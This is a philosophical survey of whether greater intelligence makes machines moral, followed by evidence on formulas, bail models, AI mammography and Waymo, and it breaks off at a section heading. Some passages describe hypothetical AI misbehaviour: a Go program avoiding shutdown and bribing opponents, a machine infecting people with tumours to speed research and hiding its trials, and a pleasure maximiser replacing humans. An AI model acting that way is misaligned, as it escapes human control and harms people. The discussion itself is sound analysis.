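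| Archangel | Has superhuman knowledge and can think a case through at once | No human weaknesses, and a willingness to judge by principles that apply to everyone |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Knows more and thinks faster | Wishes to be better people, a longer shared upbringing and broad agreement |

An impartial and kind judge who knows very little will make terrible mistakes, but will want to correct them once someone points them out. A judge who knows everything but cares only about his brother's business will do harm on purpose. Good judgement requires knowledge, but also impartiality and kindness, which determine what the judge uses that knowledge for. More knowledge and speed alone therefore do not bring a machine steadily closer to any of these ideals.

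One might reply that reasoning can itself discover impartiality. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes the best-known historical case for this, from Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle*. People once cared mainly about their family and tribe, and over the centuries they extended their concern to other nations and races. Singer thinks reasoning helped drive this change. Someone who has to justify his conduct to strangers cannot just say that his own interests matter more because they are his.

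History gives this view some support, but it is hard to interpret. People's concern for others widened as they learned more, but they were also getting richer, trading with foreigners and facing demands from the groups they had excluded. They were also human, so they already had some capacity for sympathy. A mind without that capacity might not start to care about others just because it noticed that, from a neutral point of view, it was no more important than they were.

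### Coherent agents with terrible aims

An agent might know all the facts and reason without error, yet have an appalling aim. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. One is Parfit's man who does not care about pain that falls on a future Tuesday. Another, taken from Allan Gibbard, is a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to torture people for fun. He knows what his victims feel, and part of his enjoyment comes from knowing it. He has no false beliefs, and his desire to torture doesn't conflict with any of his other desires.

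Street holds that an agent's reasons depend on the values it already has and on what follows from them. She therefore accepts that Caligula, if he really were like this, would have good reason to torture people and would be making no mistake, though the rest of us would have every reason to stop him. She thinks this conclusion sounds absurd mainly because we picture an ordinary cruel man, with other attachments and some doubts that we could appeal to in an argument. A truly coherent Caligula would be much stranger than any human being we have met.

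Moral realists, who believe in moral truths independent of what anyone wants or thinks, reject her conclusion. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argues that the victim's agony is itself a reason not to torture him, whether or not the torturer cares. On this view, Caligula is missing something important, much as a person might fail to see that an argument is invalid. Realists think the consistency of his aims doesn't justify them, just as consistency doesn't justify a set of false beliefs. Many people will find realism easier to believe than the claim that Caligula has no reason to stop.

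But even if the realist is right that Caligula is wrong, more intelligence might not change his mind. Parfit hoped that people would mostly agree about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. If we count Caligula's love of cruelty as a distorting influence, we guarantee agreement by excluding the person who disagrees. Otherwise, we still need a reason to think he would come to agree.

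Engineers could in principle come closer to building an agent with a single, perfectly coherent aim than any parent could to raising one. Children are born with needs and attachments that usually give other people something to appeal to. A machine's designers would not have to remove a human upbringing first, though nobody knows whether such a machine is practical to build.

### The convergence argument

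The view that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become moral by itself rests on three premises:

1. There are moral truths that hold for every agent, whatever it wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will discover them.
3. An agent that knows them will act on them.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, discusses the same three conditions in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, under the names moral realism, moral cognitivism and moral internalism. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Most philosophers use "cognitivism" for a different view, that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, so "discoverability" is a clearer name for the second condition.

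| Premise | Who denies it |
|---|---|
| There are moral truths for every agent | Error theorists, who think that moral claims aim at truth but are all false; expressivists, who think that moral claims express attitudes; relativists, who think that such claims are true only relative to a person or culture |
| Enough intelligence will discover them | Moral sceptics, who doubt that anyone can know such truths; philosophers who think that moral knowledge also takes feeling, experience or a good upbringing |
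| Knowing them leads to acting on them | Externalists, who think that someone can know what is right and not be moved by it |

People who deny the first premise can still oppose cruelty. Häggström quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, who says he is as certain as any realist that stamping on babies is wrong. But Blackburn's certainty expresses his own deep opposition to it, and he has no reason to expect an alien mind to reach the same attitude by thinking harder.

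People who think moral truths can be discovered usually compare them to mathematical ones. Maria Sekatskaya (2026) points out in *Against Coercion* that a human, a machine and an extraterrestrial would all accept a correct proof. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, she sees "a decent chance" that people and machines would agree about them, but she is not certain, because it is unclear how anyone discovers such truths. Mathematics has a settled method, so a better reasoner can show others where they went wrong. But moral philosophers who have read the same books and found no fallacy in each other's arguments still disagree about whether one may lie to save a life.

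For the argument to succeed, its premise about motivation must be that the moral motive always, or nearly always, outweighs competing motives. Many internalists claim only that someone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive to avoid it. A person with a weak motive to keep a promise and a strong motive to break it will usually break it. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both clearer moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, while Hume denied that reason could supply the motive at all. Sekatskaya observes that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it, because we can break moral laws but not physical ones. Yet she later writes that a machine that was a genuine moral agent would follow the objective moral truths it found, a conclusion that requires more than the recognition she describes.

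The argument requires all three premises to be true, so it is weaker than any one of them. Someone can therefore be confident that moral truths exist without being confident that clever machines will be good. As an illustration, someone who gives each premise a 60% chance of being true, independently of the others, should give all three together only about a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A realist who thinks the premises support one another would get a higher figure.

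Hendrycks sets out a similar argument but adds the condition that the true morality must be good for humans when machines apply it. If the right thing to do is to maximise the pleasure of all sentient beings, a powerful machine that discovered this might decide that people use too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds that produce pleasure more efficiently. If the truth were closer to Kant's ethics, machines might refuse to kill or lie to us but care little whether we flourish. Häggström reports a compromise that Bostrom considered for a world where only pleasure matters. The machine would turn almost all of the accessible universe into matter optimised for pleasure but leave our galaxy to us.

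Hendrycks's condition, however, concerns only human safety, which is different from moral goodness. If his pleasure-maximising machine had the correct moral theory, its decisions would be morally right and also fatal to us. Most people will take that as evidence that its theory is wrong. They may be correct, but they are then judging the machine by their existing moral beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with deferring to it because it knows better.

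Sekatskaya also describes how intelligent beings could reach moral agreement without the moral truths that realists believe in. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because they faced the same problem of moving through water. Similarly, any social species that let its members kill one another freely would probably die out, so many kinds of intelligent social beings might arrive at similar rules. Machines could come to adopt some familiar norms this way, but she says this applies only while they live in a society where cooperation benefits them. They would have no reason, on this account, to treat people decently once they no longer needed their cooperation.

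### Does the argument about AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

The orthogonality thesis is also a premise in a well-known argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that machines far more intelligent than people are a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that such machines threaten our existence.

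Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true if one reads it charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim that machines would escape our control is about general intelligence, the wide range of abilities that people have, but at a higher level. The claim that intelligence can serve any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a goal that somebody has already set. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow.

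Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. A general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. In the same way, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that winning is not the point and let the child win. They think that a generally intelligent machine could step back like this, and that nothing obvious would stop it from also asking whether its own goal was worth pursuing.

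Using the instrumental meaning throughout the argument leaves a problem, because a machine can have superhuman instrumental intelligence without being dangerous. Today's best Go programs have it within their game, but they threaten nobody because they know nothing outside it. To be dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think of all this would never think that killing people is bad, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They consider any line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary.

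In his reply, Häggström distinguishes two senses in which a thought might be accessible to the machine. If "accessible" means that the machine can consider the thought, then every thought we can have is accessible to a superintelligence. If it means that the machine can come to believe the thought, then greater intelligence sometimes makes a thought less accessible. For example, no amount of intelligence will lead a machine to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false.

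He then asks what "bad" would mean to a machine whose only goal is to win at Go. If it means "leads to fewer wins", the claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, is false. If it means "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "reduces the balance of pleasure over pain", the machine can recognise that the claim is true without being motivated by it. The point where its reasoning stops is then not arbitrary, since it considers its power supply because the power supply affects its chances of winning.

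The chess example fits this reply better than Müller and Cannon suggest. The adult reflects on the game and realises that he already cares more about the child's enjoyment than about winning. A person brought up to count grains of sand might similarly reject that life because he also gets bored and lonely. People have many aims at once and can use some of them to criticise others. A machine with only one final goal could reflect just as much and have no other aim by which to criticise it.

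Häggström accepts that a paperclip maximiser could sometimes change its goal. In one of his examples, a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises to keep a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because that leads to more paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why it could not also change its goal after realising that ecosystems are more valuable. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never been a pure paperclip maximiser.

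He later admits that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that a very intelligent mind can have a fixed final goal of that kind, which would be false if any such mind could recognize moral truths and be motivated by them. So he has answered the charge that the line is arbitrary, but he has not proved that intelligence leaves goals unchanged. The disagreement still depends on the three premises of the convergence argument, which he doubts but does not claim to have refuted. Müller and Cannon accept that purely instrumental machines could do very great damage if people design or use them badly.

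### Values as a part of intelligence

Both sides of that exchange assume that one can at least describe having a goal separately from being good at achieving it. Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that real intelligence is not divided this way. In living things, he says, knowledge and values evolved together because both helped the organism survive. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is making a value judgement and, in effect, predicting that the berry would make it ill. Its eyes pick out food and danger from the start, rather than recording a neutral scene for it to evaluate later.

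Heylighen thinks that machines would need something similar because of the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding what is relevant without examining everything. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn, so a game of about 60 turns has roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could examine them all and choose the one that best served its goal. He concludes that an agent needs many learned values to decide what deserves attention, and that a machine which judged everything by one fixed goal would face more possibilities than it could examine.

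The numbers do show that no agent can check every option, but the values that narrow the search need not be moral. A chess program handles its 10⁸⁸ sequences by learning which positions are likely to lead to a win. Evolution gave cats excellent judgement about what is relevant to catching mice without making them care about the mice. Heylighen himself writes that natural selection promotes selfishness. A mind can therefore have bad values at every level of its thinking, even if his argument makes it doubtful that a reasoner without values could become intelligent first and receive them afterwards.

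Language models do better than the cat because they pick up values from human text. Heylighen calls these values acquired preferences and contrasts them with the inherent values of organisms that have to keep themselves alive.

David Thorstad (2026) makes a more modest claim in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, responding to a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the story, people ask a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad replies that we cannot simply assume that a system this advanced would have "such a primitive understanding of morality". He described the scenario to GPT-4o, a language model he calls far from the best, and asked whether it would infect people to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, and that its purpose would be to save lives without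 causing needless harm.

One exchange with one chatbot is weak evidence of what a powerful machine would do, since describing the right choice is much easier than making it when something is at stake. Still, the example counts against stories in which the machine does harm by taking its instructions too literally. Such mistakes should become rarer as systems get better at understanding people. Thorstad is also right that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why training would go so badly wrong rather than slightly wrong.

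The usual answer to Thorstad is that understanding a norm is different from caring about it. A good con artist understands trust better than most of his victims do, and uses that understanding to cheat them. As with Chang's coding agent, knowing what people want would hold the machine back only if its objective gave weight to what they want. Otherwise its grasp of human morality would just help it keep its trials secret. Thorstad's case therefore depends on training that gives a system some concern for people as well as knowledge of them. He has some grounds for expecting this, because an agent with several aims will not sacrifice all the others to one of them. He says that he would find more money useful but does not rob banks, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

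A very capable machine might also be able to change its own values. To consider whether it would, Sekatskaya imagines a pill that would stop us caring about babies and might even make us enjoy killing them. People who care about babies would refuse it, even if they were offered a reward and risked no punishment. She suggests that a machine that truly identified with humane values would refuse to delete them. This is a good reason to expect a well-meaning machine to remain well-meaning, but the same reasoning applies to a cruel one. Caligula would refuse a pill that would make him kind, and greater intelligence would make him better at recognising such pills.

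## The view that decisions should be judged by their results, where machines often do better

On the outcome-based view, a machine's values matter only because they affect what happens to people. If software flags a tumour on a patient's scan in time, she gains the same years of life whether or not the software cares about her. The strictest form of the view is consequentialism, the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Many people who reject that theory in private life accept something close to it for courts, hospitals and roads, where the same kind of decision comes up thousands of times and people can count the results.

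Supporters of this view point out that rejecting a machine can also harm people. If its decisions would leave people better off than human ones, keeping the human decision-makers means that some people lose their health, freedom or lives. These victims are hard to identify. When a driverless car kills someone, the family knows what happened, but nobody can tell which of the people killed by tired drivers would have lived if a machine had been driving. Supporters think both kinds of victim matter equally.

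### Formulas against experts

The evidence that machines can do better is older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a prediction from the same facts. In one, a clinician reads a patient's test scores and history and forms an opinion. In the other, a clerk puts the scores into a formula. Meehl found 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner on parole would offend again. In all but one, the formula was at least as accurate as the experts.

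By 1996 there were 136 such studies, and Grove and Meehl reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula almost always equalled or beat the expert. In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published the full meta-analysis, which pooled the results of all the studies. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later passage in which Meehl put the experts' share at no more than 5%.

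In at least a third of the studies, neither the formula nor the expert clearly did better. If decisions are judged by their results, a tie still favours the formula, because a clerk can apply it in a minute and the expert can spend the time on something else. Grove and Meehl argued that when someone's health or freedom is at stake, using the less accurate of two methods is unethical as well as irrational.

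Formulas do not always make better decisions than people. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) examined rules for diagnosing particular illnesses and found them rarely superior to doctors' own judgement. Generally, the method that missed fewer sick patients also flagged more healthy ones. *Psychological AI* describes COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. It uses over 130 variables but predicts no more accurately than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Both examples are compatible with the outcome-based view, which recommends whichever method does better, but they show that someone has to check which method that is.

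### Why a formula can beat the experts it imitates

Experts are usually good at collecting relevant facts and worse at combining them, partly because they weigh the same fact differently on different occasions. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan applies the term to American courts, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same facts.

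Noise does damage even when the mistakes average out to zero. A common measure of error is to square each mistake and take the average, which gives:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average mistake, and noise is the standard deviation of the mistakes, or how widely they spread around that average. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared. Suppose doctors estimate how many days patients can safely wait for an operation. Half their estimates are four days too long and half are four days too short, so their bias is zero, their noise is four days, and their error is 0² + 4² = 16. A formula whose estimates are always three days too long has a bias of three days and no noise, so its error is 3² + 0² = 9. By this measure the formula is better, even though the doctors are right on average. The formula is also easy to improve, since someone who notices the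 pattern can subtract three days from every estimate.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that inconsistency alone can explain some of the experts' disadvantage. He studied clinicians who used test scores to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones, and fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. The formulas contained no medical knowledge that the clinicians lacked, and they reproduced any mistaken beliefs about which scores mattered. They were still more accurate than most of the clinicians, because they applied each clinician's method the same way every time.

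Consistency is a disadvantage when a case is unusual in a way the formula ignores. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should disregard the formula. Meehl accepted exceptions as clear as this one but thought they were rare.

### Bail, and the people the judges never released

After an arrest, American judges decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released, so it is a natural test for a formula. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to rank defendants by risk, using details such as the current charge and past record.

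The researchers then simulated what would happen if courts followed the model's ranking. With the same share of defendants in jail, crime would fall by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, courts could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. In the main analysis, "crime" meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. But the researchers also found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

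Any such comparison is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. It is risky to assume that the defendant would have acted like released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have noticed something the records omit, such as the defendant's behavior in the courtroom.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences in judges' leniency. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 out of 100 defendants and stricter ones release 80. The researchers know how the 90 behaved after release. If the model chooses the ten riskiest of them to jail, the researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judges released, without having to guess how anyone would have behaved.

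This method tests only how well the model chooses additional defendants to jail. The claim that courts could safely jail far fewer people also requires estimates of how defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved if the model had released them. The study based those estimates on released defendants with similar records and tested how much its results depended on the estimates.

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains how much uncertainty remains if one refuses to make any such estimate. He is commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who calculate the best and worst possible results for the machine. In the case of bail, let a wrong release cost 1 and a wrong jailing cost *c*. For each person whom the judge jailed and the machine would release, there are two possibilities. If he would have offended, the machine's error costs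 1 more than the judge's correct decision. If he would have behaved, the judge's error costs *c* more than the machine's. The gap between the best and worst results is therefore:

(1 + *c*) × the share of people whom the judge jails and the machine would release

If that share is 10% and both mistakes are equally bad, the gap is 0.2 per defendant, which could easily be larger than the machine's apparent advantage. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial in which only some judges see the machine's advice can narrow the gap. So the bail study gives good reason to think that judges often misjudge risk, but its largest figures come from simulations, and no court has achieved them.

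### Breast screening

Medicine has stronger evidence, because researchers can assign patients at random and follow them afterwards. The MASAI trial in Sweden compared two ways of reading mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

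*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women, who joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this analysis together with the trial's earlier findings on detection and workload.

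| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by about 44%. This is an impressive result, although the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI might be somewhat higher than the standard rate. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could.

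The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

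In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, in 40.4% of patients when they worked without software that highlights possible growths and in 54.8% when they used it. Most of the increase came from small adenomas, and the trial did not measure how many patients later developed cancer.

An accurate machine does not always improve the decisions of the people who use it. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Even for someone who cares only about results, it would be too early to conclude that the doctors should have let the model decide, because scores on written cases are not patient outcomes.

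### Driverless cars

The largest body of evidence about driverless vehicles comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers, calculated from police reports and mileage records. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo had 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmark, 82% fewer crashes involving cyclists and motorcyclists, and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction among the study's eleven crash types was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

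Waymo's cars are newer than most, which could explain part of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which included a comparison with recent human-driven cars that have modern driver-assistance features. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars. The reductions were 88% and 92% against all human-driven cars, so the age of the cars seems to matter little.

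These figures describe one company in the places where it operates. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a page from IIHS, an insurer-funded American road-safety institute, explains that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo provides its mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so nobody can calculate the others' crash rates.

The study also provides little evidence about deaths, which many people worry about most. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would probably have caused less than one death over the same 56.7 million miles. Even over the 200 million miles that Waymo had reached by February 2026, they would have caused only about two or three. Crash rates also omit other harms, such as a stalled car blocking an ambulance.

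### Better by which measure?

All these results are improvements by a particular measure, which someone has to choose. In the example of waiting times, the formula beat the doctors because squaring the mistakes counts a wait that is too long the same as one that is too short by as many days. If only excessive waits are dangerous, the same estimates favor the doctors, who make half of their patients wait four days too long, an average of two days per patient, while the formula makes every patient wait three days too long.

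Bail requires a similar choice. A court that follows the model could use its accuracy to reduce crime, jail fewer people, or do some of each. The right balance depends on how many nights in jail are justified to prevent one missed hearing.

In some cases, supporters of the outcome-based view can show that one option is better without people having to agree on exactly how much each outcome matters. If a policy reduces both crime and jailing, it is better than the judges' policy however the two are weighted, provided nothing else gets worse. The same is true of a screening method that catches more cancers without raising more false alarms.

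But the condition "provided nothing else gets worse" is hard to check, because nobody measures everything. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may care about things the model does not predict. In *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín describes some harms of accurate medical prediction that a trial could easily miss. A healthy woman who learns that she is at risk may spend years as a "patient-in-waiting", going to appointments for a disease she never gets. She may feel irresponsible if she refuses another test, and her doctor may feel negligent for not offering it.

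Most of these harms are themselves results, so judging by results can account for them if they are measured carefully. A hospital could ask patients about anxiety and unwanted tests and include the answers in its assessment. The harder objection is that even a complete list of who ended up better or worse off would leave out some wrongs.

### Wrongs that do not appear in the total

Suppose judges jail 260 of every 1,000 defendants. The court then switches to a more accurate model, which also jails 260 but releases 100 of the people the judges would have jailed and jails 100 others instead, and crime falls. One of those 100 others is a man who would have attended every hearing and harmed nobody. In the results, he counts as one false positive, and there are now fewer false positives than before. But he can complain that the court jailed him because of what people with similar records tend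 to do, and the fall in crime does not resolve that complaint.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made a general objection of this kind to utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that adds up everyone's welfare. A person can sensibly accept an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because he gets the benefit. Making one person suffer so that others benefit is different, even if the total gain is just as large. Rawls thought utilitarians ignored this difference by treating society as if it were one person.

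Consequentialists reply that the old system had victims of the same kind. Judges also jail people on the basis of predictions, and on the study's evidence they do it less accurately than the model. The innocent man has a complaint, but so do the innocent people whom judges jailed and the model would release, and they are separate individuals too. Rejecting the model to avoid wronging him means continuing to wrong them, and it is hard to see why they should matter less because the court has always treated them that way.

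This reply is strong when both systems do the same kind of wrong. It does not answer the objection that courts should never jail people on predictions, but anyone who holds that view has to oppose the judges' practice as well as the model.

Consequentialists can also consider more than pain and crime when they judge results. Some give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, and some count a wrongful jailing as bad in itself, apart from the suffering it causes. On such views, a system that slightly reduced crime by treating one group unfairly could have worse results overall.

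Counting rights violations among the bad results does not give rights the role most people think they have. If every wrongful jailing is equally bad, a court should knowingly jail one innocent person whenever that would prevent two other wrongful jailings, which most people think a court must not do. A consequentialist can answer that such a court would lose the public's trust and do more harm in the long run. That is probably true in most real cases, but this answer makes the wrong depend on whether people find out, and the innocent prisoner would have the same complaint even if nobody did.

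The objection is weaker when a machine improves everyone's own prospects. A woman going for breast screening does not know whether she has cancer. A method that catches more cancers without raising more false alarms gives her a better chance, so she has a reason of her own to choose it. Safer cars are similar because pedestrians and cyclists benefit as well as passengers. Bail is different because defendants know something about where they stand. A man who has missed two court dates can expect to do worse under an accurate model, and the fact that the average defendant does better gives him no reason to agree to it. Good results alone also do not settle who has the right to impose the model on him.

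### How people judge machines and each other

Most people seem more willing to judge machines by their results than to judge other people that way. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, César Hidalgo describes dozens of experiments his team ran with thousands of Americans. Participants read about an event, such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave or a tsunami warning failing to reach a coastal town. The same event could be presented as the action of a person or a machine. Participants then rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong it seemed.

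The researchers built a statistical model that predicted the wrongness rating from the ratings for harm and intention. For machines, wrongness rose with harm, and intention made little difference. For people, it depended on harm multiplied by intention, so serious harm seemed much worse when it also seemed deliberate. Hidalgo summarizes this as people judging humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. As a result, participants were less forgiving of machines than of people after accidents, especially when someone was physically hurt.

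The difference between people's ratings of machines and humans varied with the harm and intention. A simple dislike of machines would have lowered their ratings by about the same amount in every case. People may see so little intention in a machine that they judge it only by the harm, which would be reasonable. However, written scenarios given to Americans may not predict how a community reacts to a real disaster.

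Participants, however, reacted to the outcome of one event, whereas a consequentialist compares the outcomes of all the decisions a system makes with those of the alternative. If an automatic alert misses one tsunami in twenty and officials miss one in ten, a town is safer with the automatic alert. But after a miss, residents would probably be angrier with the machine than they would have been with officials, and they might replace it with people who miss twice as many tsunamis.

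## The view that moral judgement is more than calculation

Several philosophers and at least one prominent computer scientist think judging is a different activity from calculating. They think a machine can reach the right answer without having judged, much as a schoolboy can copy the right answer without having solved the problem. On the outcome-based view, a judge and a formula are two ways of producing the same thing, and a court should use whichever does it better. These critics reject that comparison, but they need not dispute the results on bail or breast screening.

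People who hold this view disagree about what the machine lacks. Some say it has not lived a human life. Others say it is not committed to the world being one way rather than another, or does not care how things turn out. The difference matters because some of these gaps should eventually show up in the machine's decisions, while others might never do so.

### Arendt and the problem-solvers

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt drew one of the best-known contrasts between judgement and calculation in "Lying in Politics", her essay on the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War that American newspapers published in 1971. She described the planners as intelligent men, proud of being rational, who attached percentages to the risks and returns of each option. They "did not judge; they calculated", she wrote. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) traces this passage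 into later criticism of computers. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Lying and Politics*, Arendt concluded that the planners trusted their theories so much that when the facts contradicted those theories, they decided the facts were wrong.

Arendt thought political judgement deals with situations that no general rule covers, though there may be precedents. Following Kant, she held that people judge such a situation partly by imagining how it looks to others. Someone who judges a war only by calculating probabilities leaves this step out.

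A decision theorist could reply that the planners calculated badly. Probabilities are supposed to change when new data arrive, and someone who throws out data because they don't fit has stopped following the formula. This seems right about the facts. But before the planners could calculate, somebody had to decide how much a burnt village counted against a gain in American prestige. Arendt's contrast between judging and calculating is therefore between two things that people do, and it doesn't show that a machine can do only one of them.

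### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made that further claim. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot whose most famous version imitated a psychotherapist. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reports that he was greatly concerned when users believed the program was intelligent. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation* and quotes Arendt on the planners.

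Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing, according to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Deciding is a computation that someone could in principle program. Choosing comes from judgement, which takes account of non-mathematical factors such as emotions. For example, a scheduling program can decide which of two nurses will work on Christmas Day. A ward manager who remembers that one of them lost her husband in the autumn may choose differently. A programmer could add bereavement as a variable, but the program would apply it without any experience of loss.

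Weizenbaum thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to a certain range of human affairs, however intelligent it became. His claim was about socialisation, by which he meant the way a being acquires knowledge from its experience of the world, and a computer's experience must differ from a person's. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took Weizenbaum's book to be saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum pointed out that he had written the opposite, that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer might attain.

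He wrote that computers might therefore reach "correct" decisions in court or in psychiatry, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that since nobody can now make computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The two remarks are in tension, because "now" suggests that a wise computer might one day be possible, while "always" rules it out. His argument about socialisation supports the stronger claim that no computer could ever be wise, provided that wisdom requires a human upbringing, which is the assumption a critic is most likely to doubt.

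One can also fairly ask why the basis for a decision matters if the decision is correct. The housing system that ranked a seriously ill man 40th because he had always paid his rent is easy to fault, since his payment record has little to do with his need. A better system could take his illness into account. Weizenbaum would have to say that something was still wrong, because the system would not know what it is like to be ill.

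Weizenbaum gave a different answer about psychotherapy. McCarthy could not see the objection to a computer therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, while harming the patient. He feared that people who took their troubles to a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects. He offered this prediction as a belief rather than a finding, but researchers could investigate it.

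### Smith on reckoning and judgment

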